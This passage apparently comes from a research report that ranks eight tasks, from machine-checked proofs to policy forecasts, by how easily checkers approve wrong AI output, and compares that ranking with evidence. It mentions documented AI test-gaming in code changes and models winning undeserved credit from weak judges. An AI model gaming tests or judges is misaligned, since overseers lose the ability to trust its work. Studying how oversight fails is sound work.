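Researchers would have to repeat the measurements every year with new models to test the predicted dates. Forecasters could publish a probability that each field will reach a crossover by a given date and be penalized by the squared error. A 70% forecast would receive a penalty of 0.09 if the crossover happened and 0.49 if it didn't. The average penalty would show how good the date forecasts were, which could be poor even if the ranking had the order right.

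### The worked ranking against the evidence

In the compromise ranking, the proof was the safest task and the policy forecast was the most exposed. The evidence so far allows only a partial comparison.

| Task, in predicted order | Evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine-checked proof | Lean almost never accepts a false proof, though the formal statement may be the wrong one | Match |
| 2. Code change | Many documented cases of test-gaming | Mismatch on where the first cases appear |
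| 3. Court brief | More than 2,000 known cases of invented material, but no false approval rate | Cannot be judged |
| 4. Screening mammogram | Error rates for readers, but no test of convincing AI mistakes | Cannot be judged |
| 5. Tax return | None | Cannot be judged |
| 6. Company valuation | Professionals often disagree, but no test of wrong valuations | Cannot be judged |
| 7. Strategy memo | None | Cannot be judged |
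| 8. Policy forecast | None for AI forecasts that checkers approved | Cannot be judged |

Wen and colleagues' students approved many wrong programs, but they had only the tests they wrote themselves. The ranking assumes that a project's tests and a maintainer both check the change, so the mismatch for code does not mean that its checks are among the worst. The maintainer's check matters, since METR's maintainers would have rejected many changes that had passed the tests. Nobody has measured how many wrong changes pass both checks.

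Experiments outside the eight tasks support some of the factors used in the ranking. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, a weak judge gave the model much more undeserved credit than a strong one did, with everything else the same. Physicians who disagreed with an AI about a dermatology question switched to its answer 64% of the time when only the AI was right and 35% of the time when only the physician was right. For laypeople judging answers to patients' questions, the gap between good and poor answers was just 8 points. The physician and layperson studies used different questions and models, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

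The reading experiment fits the ranking only if the ranking is based on the check people actually perform. A careful reader could have found the answers in the passage, so the best available check was fairly easy, but the readers had no time to do it.

These results test one factor at a time and can't show whether the combined ranking is right. Only the proof and the code change have enough evidence for even a rough comparison, so nobody can yet calculate a meaningful rank correlation for the eight tasks.
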